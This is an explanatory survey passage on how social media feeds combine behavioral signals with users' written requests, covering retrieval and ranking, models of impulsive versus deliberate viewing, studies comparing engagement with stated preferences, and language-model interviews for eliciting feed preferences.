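# Written prompts and behavioral signals in user-controlled recommendation

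## How a feed is ranked and where a written request enters

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a stock too large to browse. Social media and video apps use these systems to fill their feeds, and for most of their history the systems have relied on behavior, meaning what people watch, like, skip and share. By late 2026, several of the largest also accepted requests in ordinary language. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced the option for Threads in *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reported its arrival on Facebook in October. YouTube is testing a typed "custom feed" in the United States.

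Suppose a user types "more long history videos, fewer pranks" into one of these feeds. That evening, the user watches a prank clip to the end, then scrolls past a forty-minute film about the Hanseatic League after ten seconds. The system now has a written request and a viewing record from the same person, and the two conflict. Neither is obviously a mistake, since the user may well mean the request and still enjoy pranks. The feed's next videos depend on where the ranking system uses each one.

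### Retrieval and ranking

Examining every item closely for every user would take too much computation, so a feed selects and ranks items in stages. Instagram's Explore, where people discover new posts, is a well-documented example. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, retrieval fetches up to 1,500 photos and videos. An early ranking stage cuts these to 100, and a late ranking stage puts the 100 in order.

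Retrieval has to use little computation per item, because it searches the whole stock. Meta (2023) described one of its main retrieval techniques in an engineering post about Explore. Two separate neural networks each produce an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. One network takes only facts about the user, the other only facts about the item, and training moves users close to the items they engage with. Because the networks run separately, Meta can compute the items' positions in advance. When someone opens the app, the system only has to place that person on the map and look up the nearest items. However, neither network can use facts about the user and item as a pair, such as how often this user has watched this creator, and those facts are usually the most predictive.

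Other retrieval sources are simpler. Some fetch items similar to ones the user has liked, saved or shared, some fetch posts from authors the user has engaged with, and some fetch what is popular. All but the last start from past engagement. A user who has watched hundreds of prank videos and no history videos is therefore placed among the pranks on the map, and the 1,500 candidates may include hardly any long history videos. Ranking cannot add the missing videos, since it only orders what retrieval has fetched.

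In late ranking a heavier network predicts, for each remaining item, how likely the user is to do each of a long list of things. For Explore the list includes liking the post, saving it, following its author, watching more than 95% of a video, watching less than three seconds of a reel, and clicking "Not Interested". The system then adds the predictions up. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write the usual form of the sum as

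score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

where u is the user, i is the item, and k runs through the signals that the system takes into account. The term fₖ(u, i) is the value of signal k for this user and this item, usually the predicted probability of one action. The weight wₖ sets how much that action counts, and it is negative for actions that express dislike. A few signals do not depend on the user at all. One of those in Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* is an estimate of how informative a post is, which comes from a language model.

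The same sum turns up elsewhere. In the code for its For You feed, which it updated in May 2026, X predicts fifteen actions, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and multiplies each by a weight. Invented numbers for the history-and-pranks user make the arithmetic concrete:

| Predicted action | Weight | Prank clip | History film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches nearly to the end | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
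| Likes | 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Clicks "Not Interested" | −5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **Score** | | **0.70** | **0.39** |

The prank scores well above the history film, even though this user is more likely to like the film and less likely to reject it. With these predictions, the weight on likes would have to rise from 2 to above 17.5 for the film to rank higher. The result also depends heavily on which actions the score counts. Watching 95% of a forty-minute film demands far more of a viewer than watching 95% of a twenty-second clip. Meta partly corrects for this on Explore with another prediction that compares a viewer only with people who watched reels of the same length.

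Platforms typically choose the weights through A/B tests, live experiments that give different groups of users different versions of the system. After scoring, platforms make a few final adjustments. X, for instance, lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and removes spam and violent material.

### Behavior, buttons, requests and profiles

A behavioral signal is anything a system records from use and treats as evidence of preference, such as watch time, clicks, skips, and likes. A like is a deliberate act, but feeds treat it as another form of engagement. These signals are plentiful and require no extra effort from the user. YouTube's homepage recommendations rely mainly on watch history.

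Taps on buttons such as "Not interested" and survey ratings of videos are explicit signals, but each covers a single item, so the system has to guess how far the judgment extends to other items. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), who describe a conversational feed system at Meta in *Shape Your Feed*, point out that a tap on "Show Less" doesn't show whether the user dislikes the topic, the creator or the tone. Hutchinson reports that Facebook may now follow a tap on "Interested" or "Not interested" with a question that the user can answer in their own words.

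Such an answer is already a written request, a preference that the user types in ordinary language. A request can cover a whole class of items, including items the user has never watched. It may apply only for the moment or indefinitely, and it may include conditions. Carroll and colleagues' examples include "Never recommend me war movies" and a wish to see no political content after eight in the evening.

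A text profile is a readable description of a user's interests. It can look like a written request on the screen, but a language model usually infers it from the user's behavior. The user may be able to edit it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta builds the profile for Instagram's "Your Algorithm" page. A language model reads a sample of the user's recent activity and proposes interests as short phrases. A separate step then searches the user's history for events that support each phrase, and the system drops phrases with too little support. For display, Meta requires at least three supporting events. The system also uses these events to merge near-duplicates, because two phrases based on the same activity probably describe one interest. The user sees a ranked selection from a longer list of interests.

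The user in the example would probably find "pranks" on that page, could delete it, and could type in "long history videos". The new phrase would appear in the same list as the inferred ones, but Meta's system treats the two differently. An inferred entry is a claim about past behavior and may expire when the supporting activity fades. An entry the user adds needs no supporting activity. The system stores it separately from the model's output and gives it precedence over later inferences until the user changes it. An edit to the profile is therefore effectively a written request, while entries the user has never touched are still behavioral evidence, even though they appear as text.

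A search query differs from both because it asks for one set of results, not a change to the feed. Someone who searches for "Hanseatic League" has not asked to see videos or posts about medieval trade every day. At Facebook, Meta's *Facebook Search AI system* is separate from the system that ranks the feed. YouTube does use search history to inform future recommendations, but there the query works as a behavioral signal, a record of what someone once looked for. YouTube's custom feed falls somewhere in between. The typed prompt produces a separate feed next to the ordinary Home feed, and the videos a person watches in that separate feed may influence Home.

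### Where text can enter

The standard score has no obvious place for a written request. Xu and colleagues write Meta's production model as a function of the item, the user's past behavior and the current context, none of which is a statement of what the user wants. Their comparison suggests that past behavior does not make such a statement redundant. They took feed items that matched or clashed with the preferences in a user's text profile and compared the production model's predictions of "Show Less" and "Show More" taps. At the 90th percentile, the predicted probability of "Show Less" was 0.208 for matching items and 0.199 for clashing ones, a tiny difference in the wrong direction. For "Show More" it was 0.289 for matching items and 0.212 for clashing ones, a difference in the right direction but too small to carry out an instruction. The text has to come in separately, and it can do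 so at retrieval, in ranking, or through a filter.

At retrieval, text changes which items can be ranked at all. Carroll and colleagues argue that this matters because a re-ranker working on too narrow a pool has nothing suitable to promote, as with the user whose history is full of pranks. A language model could judge how well each item fits a request, but with billions of items, every request would require billions of judgments. They therefore have a language model make a large number of these judgments beforehand and train a pair of embedding models to imitate them. The models represent the request and each item as points in the same space, where closeness indicates a good fit. This is the two-network technique from Explore, with the user's sentence replacing the user's history. Because the items' positions are already computed, each new request requires only a single computation. Their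 tests used a public dataset of about 87,000 films, so they show that the method works on a catalogue of that size but don't establish that it works on billions of items.

Meta uses a comparable method in production. The system that Guo and colleagues describe uses an interest in the profile both as a search phrase, which it expands with rewordings suited to the user, and as a map position from which it looks up nearby items. If events in the user's history support the interest, the system also starts from those, looking for items that are both on the topic and close to what the user has watched before. When someone who has never watched long history videos has just typed "long history videos", the system has to rely mostly on the phrase and the map position. It adds the resulting candidates to the ordinary ones before ranking.

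In ranking, text changes the order of the pool. Systems generally estimate how well each candidate matches what the user has asked for and combine that estimate with the predicted actions. Xu and colleagues use a fairly small language model to make the estimate. Production rankers store each candidate's features as codes and vectors, so their system first turns these back into words, then gives the model the candidates and the user's text profile together. The model scores the whole list in one pass of about a third of a second. The system is built to take typed and spoken requests, but in the live test people could only tap on options that a language model had written for them, so the test is better evidence about the ranking method than about free text. Guo and colleagues temporarily boost newly declared interests in ranking and can also reserve a few of the top positions for them. Reserving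 a position is a stronger measure than a boost because the item no longer has to beat other candidates on predicted engagement.

A filter removes items regardless of their score. Older filters match literal words. X drops posts that contain a user's muted keywords, and Meta's *User Control* page gives the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts with "steak" in the caption or hashtags. Such a filter would miss a prank video whose caption never mentions pranks. Newer filters match meaning. *Shape Your Feed* removes any candidate whose match with the user's stated preferences falls below a threshold. *Compass* (2026), which works on top of existing recommenders, removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user sees them.

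Filters remove videos effectively, but they can't add a history video to a feed. To show more of something, Compass has to insert videos itself or simulate engagement, so that the underlying recommender learns the preference as it would from real behavior. Filters are also less precise than many requests. The user in the example asked for fewer pranks, not none, which requires either ranking or a count of the pranks already shown.

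The two parts of the request therefore need different treatment. Providing "more long history videos" depends mainly on retrieval, while ranking or a filter can handle "fewer pranks". Meanwhile, every prank the user finishes is added to the watch history that both retrieval and ranking use. Which has more influence, the written request or the watch history, on the first evening and after a month of such evenings? And when the settings page lists "long history videos" as one of the user's interests, how much can the user learn from that about what actually determines which videos appear?

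## What behavior reveals about a person's preferences, and where it misleads

Adding up predicted clicks, likes and watch time makes sense only if these actions show what people want. Economists call this idea revealed preference. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 as a way to study consumers without measuring the satisfaction they get from their purchases. If a person picks x when y is also available, an observer infers that the person likes x at least as much as y. The person doesn't have to explain the choice or even understand it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to feeds, where a ranking system treats engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

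The inference depends on how well the observer knows the options. A shopper can compare everything on the shelf, but someone watching a prank clip can only finish it, swipe to a video they haven't seen yet, or close the app. If retrieval never fetched any long history videos, finishing the prank doesn't show how the user would choose between pranks and history. Even the ten seconds that the user in the example spent on the film about the Hanseatic League are ambiguous, because the user may have lacked interest or just had less than forty minutes to spare.

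### The argument for ranking by behavior

The argument for relying on behavior has three premises: people choose things they value, behavioral data is plentiful, and behavior reveals tastes that nobody thinks to state. If all three hold, a system that observes people closely enough hardly needs to ask them anything.

Almost any information system already has a record of its users' behavior, as *BPR* (2012), a paper on learning personal rankings from behavior, points out. But most of that record is passive behavior, such as viewing posts, which takes the least thought. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used a browser plugin to record what people did on X over 24 hours. They collected 31,536 post views from 1,023 people, but only 961 likes, reposts and replies that they could analyze, from just 149 people.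 Answers to survey questions are rarer still. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes them as sparse but of high quality, and aims to rank videos by combining them with the much denser record of clicks, likes and skips.

The premise about unstated tastes has good support. Meta found that whether a video matches someone's interests depends on its sound, production style and mood as well as its topic. Few people would think to ask for a calm narrator, but a viewing record can reveal this preference if they keep staying with videos that have one. However, the record covers only what the system has shown, and it lags behind changes in taste. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu (RedNote). One had searched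 so often for the anime *Haikyuu!!* that her feed filled with its merchandise. When she moved on to another series and searched for that instead, *Haikyuu!!* merchandise kept appearing. Others had looked something up once for a single task and then found their feeds full of it.

### When impulse and judgment share control

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, dispute the premise that people choose what they value. Their example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by behavior will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host moves it somewhere else. Refilling would probably be right if the bowl had held salad, though the host would see the same nearly empty bowl in both cases.

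Their model treats a user as two decision-makers. An impulsive one, system 1, reacts to the item on the screen. A deliberate one, system 2, looks ahead and cares about how the user spends the time. Whenever a video appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. System 2 controls the decision only when system 1 has no interest. Four numbers describe the situation:

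- v is the average value of a video to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in that time.
- q is the probability, after each video, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the probability that a video appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", a word for snacks that are hard to stop eating.

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each one brings a net gain of v − W. After that the user would like to leave, but can't do so until a video fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average. They bring system 2 nothing, and each one costs W. The expected number of videos per visit, E[T], and the expected net value of the visit to system 2, E[S], are therefore

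E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the second expression is negative, the user doesn't open it, and both quantities are zero.

In this example, every video lasts one minute, v is 3, W is 1, and q starts at 0.8. The values of v and W come from one of the paper's plots. The table compares the original feed with two changes a platform might make to it.

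| Feed | p | q | Minutes per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish videos | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Videos that hold system 2's interest longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 28 |

In the original feed, the user watches for five minutes, gains 2 in value from each, and leaves. Making the videos more moreish adds nine minutes that the user doesn't want. Watch time nearly triples, while the value of the visit falls from 10 to 1. The feed in the last row has the same watch time as the moreish one, but the user is far better off than with the original feed. A platform that measures only visit length cannot tell these two outcomes apart.

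If the platform keeps raising p, visits lengthen to 15 minutes at p = 10/11 (about 0.91), where the user gains nothing. Beyond that point, the user stops opening the app. Someone monitoring watch time would see it rise steadily, then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero net value.

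Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, so a feed doesn't necessarily need to avoid everything that appeals to impulse. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, and the other numbers stay the same. Watch time and the value of a visit then rise together until p reaches about 0.55, where the user is best off and a visit is worth 11.5. After that, the value of a visit falls while watch time keeps rising, until p reaches about 0.94 and a visit is worth nothing.

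Watch time can mislead even about someone who never acts on impulse. In the paper's example, a user watches a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have been enough, and stays longer because the task isn't finished. With p at zero, videos with v = 3 and q = 0.5 take two minutes per visit and are worth 4, while a drawn-out series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 takes five minutes and is worth 2.5.

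Engagement is a fair guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues show that under these conditions, a platform that maximizes engagement gives the user close to the best possible result. Whether any real feed meets them is an empirical question that can't be settled within the model, since a platform does not observe p, q or v. The model also assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones, which is a moral judgment as much as a psychological one.

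Coming back the next day should be better evidence of value than staying on for another video, because system 2 controls whether the user opens the app. In *Retentive Relevance*, a survey measure of how users perceive individual posts predicted next-day return significantly better than engagement signals did, especially for people with little history on the platform. So even a company that cares only about whether users return has a reason to survey them.

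### Engagement compared with people's own answers

Milli and colleagues tested how far engagement and stated preference diverge on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while an overlay hid them. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, answering whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one and what emotions it expressed and provoked. For political tweets, they also judged the slant and any hostility toward the other side.

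Participants rated tweets from the engagement-based ranking only slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline, so at least for political tweets, time spent and ratings support opposite conclusions about what people prefer. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt somewhat worse about those opponents afterward.

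The comparison with recent tweets is demanding in one respect, because the chronological timeline already reflects people's deliberate choices about whom to follow. But that timeline doesn't use any predictions of what a person will like, and users reported that Twitter's predictions improved on it very little.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person. They scored a "yes" as 1, indifference as 0 and a "no" as −1, and took the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly twenty the person had rated. This timeline was bound to do well on stated preference, but it was also less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, and contained less hostility between political groups. Almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other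 side stayed about the same.

This finding may be partly due to the small pool of tweets, half of which came from the engagement-based ranking. That pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward opponents, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The study captured their timelines at a single point in time, so it can't show how months of ranking by stated preference would affect a feed or the people who write for it.

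Epstein and colleagues found that how well behavior reflects people's values also depends on which behavior a system counts. They asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They measured how closely the two sets of values matched, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. Among these posts, the ones X's algorithm was more likely to promote had a negative match, at −0.15. The mismatch was stronger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study Republicans showed a slight match.

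The posts that participants liked or reposted fitted their values, with averages between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to did not, averaging −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but according to Epstein and colleagues, X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A system that learns from angry replies may show more posts that provoke them and then collect more replies. This explanation fits the researchers' data, but they have not tested it causally.

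What a reply reveals about a person's preferences depends on the options they had. Someone who replies to an infuriating post chose replying over staying silent when the post was already on their screen. This doesn't show whether they would have chosen to see the post.

Meta checked its own guesses about users' interests in a similar way and published the results in January 2026. It asked randomly chosen viewers of Facebook Reels how well the video they had just watched matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules of thumb had marked as true interests, only 48.3% were matches according to the viewers (the rules' precision). The rules identified 45.4% of the videos that did match and classified 59.5% of all videos correctly.

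These three figures imply that about 39% of the videos were matches. Picking videos at random would have had a precision of about 39%, so the old rules did only modestly better than chance. Declaring that no video matched anyone's interests would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were. But the figures describe Meta's particular heuristics and don't set a limit on what behavior can reveal.

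Meta's next step suggests that the limit is considerably higher. The company trained a small additional model to predict the survey answers, largely from the main ranking model's existing predictions, together with new features describing user behavior and the videos. Precision rose to 63.2%, though more than a third of the videos the new model picked out still didn't match. The share of matching videos found rose to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose to 71.5%. Much of the information still came from behavior, and the survey answers provided a better way to interpret it.

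Meta then added the predicted answer to the final ranking score, modestly boosting videos likely to match the user's interests and demoting those unlikely to. It also used the model at the retrieval stage to find more candidates. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the change seems to have moved engagement and user value in the same direction. But the question asked only about interest, so the user who wants fewer pranks could truthfully give every prank a 5.

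*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) looked for the same conflict within individuals. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to react instinctively to a mock feed of eight Facebook posts. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among those posts according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content at most one coin.

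The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. This result is partly due to selection, because Kim and colleagues wanted to learn how people explain this gap and excluded the four people who didn't show one. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is. Of the 38 people who reached the check for a gap, 34 did show one, but a one-minute exercise with a few dozen paid online participants is not enough to support an estimate.

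The interviews are more informative. One participant had liked a single conspiracy-theory post and was then shown many similar posts they didn't want. Participants also arranged up to 15 posts into an ideal feed for a fictional person. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did. Most participants favored accurate and balanced content. Unlike the stated-preference timelines on Twitter, their feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement-based ranking. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Kim and colleagues' participants were choosing for somebody else from a deliberately mixed set. Four of the 20 participants produced something close to an engagement-based feed. Two did so deliberately, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two wanted trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources to trust, so their choices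 departed from their values because of lack of knowledge rather than impulse.

### Behavior as a message to the algorithm

Many users know that the system infers their preferences from their behavior, and they act accordingly. Li and colleagues use the term "intentional implicit feedback" for ordinary actions, such as skipping or clicking, that people take to influence what the platform recommends. Of their 34 interviewees, 20 ignored or swiped past posts for this reason, 19 started searches, and 14 clicked on posts. Four deliberately lingered, for instance by watching a video to the end or replaying it. One man spent more time on snowboarding videos than on badminton videos because snowboarding was his new interest and the platform had already detected his interest in badminton.

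These tactics were at least as common as the official controls. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* counts 44 instances of interviewees describing how they adjusted their feeds through deliberate ordinary behavior, and 31 through explicit tools such as the "Not interested" button. For getting more variety, the counts were 24 and 5. Some people found swiping quicker than using these tools. One avoided "Not interested" because she feared that a post might not reach those who needed it if many people pressed the button.

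Preferences are especially hard to infer from behavior when people skip things they like. Li and colleagues open their paper with Ariela, a design student whose Douyin feed has become repetitive. She quickly skips videos of a kind she usually enjoys, hoping to get something different. The standard inference, that she dislikes these videos, is wrong.

A defender of revealed preference could reply that Ariela did choose what she preferred, since she gave up one funny video for the chance of a more varied feed. This preserves the definition, but the options are now future feeds, and nobody can interpret her choice without knowing how she believes skipping will change the feed. The platform has only a record that she left a video early. In effect, she was stating a preference, but she could express it only by staying or leaving.

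Users can't be sure how a platform will interpret these messages. One interviewee searched for exam centers and received posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Another finished one long video and then had to mark related posts as "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. A third talked loudly about topics near the phone so the app would overhear. The interviews record what people tried and noticed afterward, so they can't establish which tactics worked.

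Li and colleagues propose that platforms distinguish feedback by the user's intention as well as by the type of action. A user may finish a video on impulse, out of real interest, or to train the feed, and a log of watch times looks the same in all three cases. The user in the example might leave the Hanseatic League film running while washing the dishes, to get more like it. The platform would record forty minutes of attention although the user wasn't watching, but it would still be right to conclude that the user wants more history videos. The user could have made the intention clear by typing a request instead.

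## What a written request conveys, and what it leaves out

A typed request such as "more long history videos" expresses a stated preference, meaning what a person says they want. But it is only one sample of what that person might say. The same user could truthfully say in a survey that pranks interest them, then type "fewer pranks" an hour later.

A reflective preference is what a person would want after considering their goals and how they wish to spend their attention. No system can record it directly, because it depends on thinking the person may never have done. A written request is evidence of it, and often better evidence than finishing a video, because the user has to stop watching to write it. But a user can also type "no more pranks ever" while irritated and later regret it.

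### What text can carry

In a written request, users can ask for things they have never watched, rule things out, and give reasons and conditions. Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, asked people to describe their taste in films. One participant avoided horror when alone at home because thoughts of the characters troubled them. A viewing log might show that this person seldom watches horror, but not that watching it alone is worse for them. Another disliked action films because fights gave them a headache, which suggests that a boxing drama would be a poor choice too.

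Text can also express an aspiration. Sanner and colleagues cite earlier research in which people subscribed to podcasts they aspired to hear but listened to others. Such a gap would have interfered with their own comparison of two ways of describing the same taste, so they collected both descriptions in one sitting from 153 paid raters. Each rater wrote a short paragraph about the films they liked and another about those they disliked, then named five films of each kind. The raters later scored 40 films, 20 of which the researchers had picked at random from popular and less popular titles.

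A language model ranked the films from only the rater's paragraph about likes, with three other raters' descriptions and favorites as examples. Conventional recommenders used the five liked titles. The table gives a standard measure of ranking quality that reaches 1 when the films a person rates highest come first.

| Basis for the ranking | Random films | Films not yet seen |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 0.650 | 0.571 |
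| Five liked titles (best conventional method) | 0.644 | 0.577 |
| Popularity alone | 0.624 | 0.534 |

The description did about as well as the titles and took a median of 67 seconds, against 174 for the titles. But the margins of error are 0.03 to 0.04, and neither did much better than popularity. The raters also hadn't seen 73% of the films they scored, so for those films the test compared one stated preference with another, not with what people went on to watch. The test also involved newcomers, about whom a system knows almost nothing, so it can't show how a paragraph compares with years of viewing history.

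Adding what people disliked brought no meaningful gain, which is surprising because people naturally express exclusions in words. When the model worked from descriptions alone, its published scores with and without the dislikes were identical to three decimal places on all four sets of films. Either the added text barely changed the ranking or the table contains an error, so the result is weak evidence that dislikes are uninformative.

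Later studies have improved the methods for reading such text. Kusano et al. (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?*, tested models that turn text into map positions, as in retrieval. On film and job data, the largest model placed 39% of the suitable items in its top ten, compared with 32% for keyword matching. Most of the gain came from the job data. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) replaced people's own words with generated ones, using a language model to turn critics' film reviews into short passages beginning "I like". These passages are closer to text profiles than to requests, because they can't express an interest that is missing from the reviews.

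### The decisions inside "fewer pranks"

A written request can mislead a system if it is incomplete, made up on the spot, shaped by how the writer wishes to appear, or out of date.

The request "fewer pranks" leaves a lot unspecified. It doesn't specify whether a magic trick played on a passerby counts as a prank. "Fewer" could refer to videos or to minutes. If a user watches eight twenty-second prank clips and one forty-minute history film in an evening, most of the videos are pranks, but most of the time goes to history. The user may want the limit only on weeknights, or may want an exception for one favorite creator. The request also omits the user's reason for wanting fewer pranks, which determines which ones should go.

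Perhaps the user enjoys pranks but loses too much of the evening to them. Limiting the number would then be enough, and the system could keep the pranks with the highest predicted engagement. Or perhaps the user hates seeing people humiliated and has no objection to gentler pranks. With four candidate clips and invented scores, the two readings give these results:

| Prank clip | Score | Limit of two pranks | No humiliation |
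|---|---|---|---|
| A fake parking fine reduces a driver to tears | 0.74 | Shown | Removed |
| A prankster knocks over a stranger's groceries | 0.70 | Shown | Removed |
| Friends fill a colleague's office with balloons | 0.58 | Removed | Shown |
| A grandmother swaps the salt and the sugar | 0.52 | Removed | Shown |

Both feeds satisfy the request as written because each contains two pranks instead of four, but they have no prank in common. If the user objects to humiliation, the limit keeps the clips they wanted removed. If they tend to finish both kinds of prank, the viewing record won't show which feed they want, but asking them one question would.

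### An experiment with feed interviews

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such questions produce better feeds. The researchers argue that there is an "articulation gap": people want custom feeds but, when describing one, fail to foresee the choices that matter. They recruited 400 Americans who regularly used Twitter/X and had each describe a feed in their own words. They then randomly assigned them to one of two ways of producing a second description.

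One group answered questions from a language model, GPT-5, in three stages. The model first asked about purpose, such as whether a post should give practical advice or break news. It then asked which borderline topics belonged in the feed. Finally, it asked about qualities such as tone. One question asked whether humor should be playful or could include sharper roasts and mild profanity. After each answer, participants marked the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The model then wrote a detailed description, which they could correct.

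Participants in the control group had no interview. They wrote the second description themselves and were instructed to consider the same things: what the feed was for, which topics they wanted, how they wanted to feel, and what to prioritize or avoid.

For each description, the system searched 10,000 to 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, discarded irrelevant ones, and scored the rest. Participants saw their two feeds side by side in random order, rated the top twenty posts in each, and said which feed they preferred overall.

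| How participants produced the second description | Preferred the second feed | Neutral | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions only | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Both rows compare the second feed with the one from the participant's own first attempt. Nobody directly compared an interview feed with one from the written instructions, but the difference between the groups was modest and statistically significant. In the interview group, participants liked 56% of the posts in the second feed, up from 50% in the first, and disliked 22%, down from 28%.

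The instructions alone achieved little because many people hardly changed what they had written. Several said their two feeds felt the same, and some had struggled to know what to write. A general reminder to think about unwanted content doesn't bring particular cases to mind, but the interviewer supplied them. It asked one participant what region "my community" meant, and the participant answered northeast Ohio. Another had asked only for sports news in general, then named four leagues in the interview, none of them soccer. The feed from the first description was mostly soccer. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions or pasted them in, which is easier than thinking of the options unaided. The interview took longer, but participants found it no more mentally demanding than writing with instructions, and slightly less frustrating.

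The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of asking people questions. A language model wrote the interview group's final descriptions and added examples of posts deserving high, middling and low scores, while the control group's descriptions were what participants typed. A third group, in which the model expanded people's text without asking them anything, would have shown how much of the gain came from the rewriting. Participants may also have recognized the interview feed and favored it because they had put more work into it.

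More detail also made some feeds worse. A sizable share of those who preferred their first feed found the interview feed repetitive or too narrow. One participant wanted Star Wars posts and got more of them from the original description, apparently because the extra preferences diluted the main one. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could prompt people to ask for kinds of posts that hardly existed. The system also scored each post separately, so it couldn't carry out requests about the overall mix, such as a limit on the number of pranks, no matter how good the interview was.

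### Questions from a language model

An earlier paper, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), compared written descriptions with answers to questions. Each of 388 participants had five minutes to convey their preferences about one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph. Others answered GPT-4's yes-or-no questions, answered its open-ended questions, or judged test cases it invented. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

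Questioning led to better predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed. The yes-or-no questions did better in every comparison, though for the moral question the sample was too small to establish a difference. For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. This may have been chance, but some people had written rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

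GPT-4 had only a simple instruction to ask informative questions, but newer work trains models for the task. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start from a complete user profile, generate questions that its contents would answer, and remove those answers from the profile one by one. They then train a model to ask the questions that would restore the missing parts, and report that it became significantly better at drawing out preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a questioner that records only preferences for which the conversation provides evidence, and records nothing when the user has no strong view. This rule addresses a problem that Popowski and colleagues noticed, which is that people answer questions they don't care about and the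 system then gives those answers too much weight.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Restoring a profile makes sense if a complete set of preferences exists before anyone asks about it. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. In 1995, Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed experiments in which people seemed to form their preferences while answering. One took place in a Las Vegas casino and used pairs of bets such as these, with each chip worth 25 cents:

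- The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

The two bets, a safer one and a long shot, are each worth nine chips on average. Players chose them about equally often, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the long shot. So did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price in money draws attention to the amounts, while choosing gives more weight to the chance of winning.

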